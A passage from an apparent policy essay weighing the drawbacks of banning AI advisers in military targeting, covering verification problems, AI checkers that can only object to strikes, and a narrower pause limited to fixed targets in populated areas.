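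A ban on AI advisers could have serious drawbacks. Forces would lose whatever accuracy AI adds, and they might go back to slower methods that also kill civilians, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. A ban would not have corrected the Minab record, though it might have shortened the first day's target list enough for somebody to check it. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers AI checkers. A checker that can only object to a strike is arguably not the basis for a targeting decision, and it would be worth keeping.

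Militaries would object that their enemies wouldn't stop. Compliance would be very hard to verify, since an AI adviser is software on a classified network and leaves no visible trace on the missile. The conditions for lifting the moratorium are also demanding, and if large language models never become fully explainable, the temporary ban could become permanent.

A narrower pause might be easier to accept. It could apply only to buildings and other fixed targets in populated areas, and end for each system once it had passed tests on old cases with known answers. It would not cover mobile launchers or incoming missiles. Commanders would give up less because a building will usually still be there a week later, which leaves time to photograph the site and check for signs of civilian use, such as a schoolyard.
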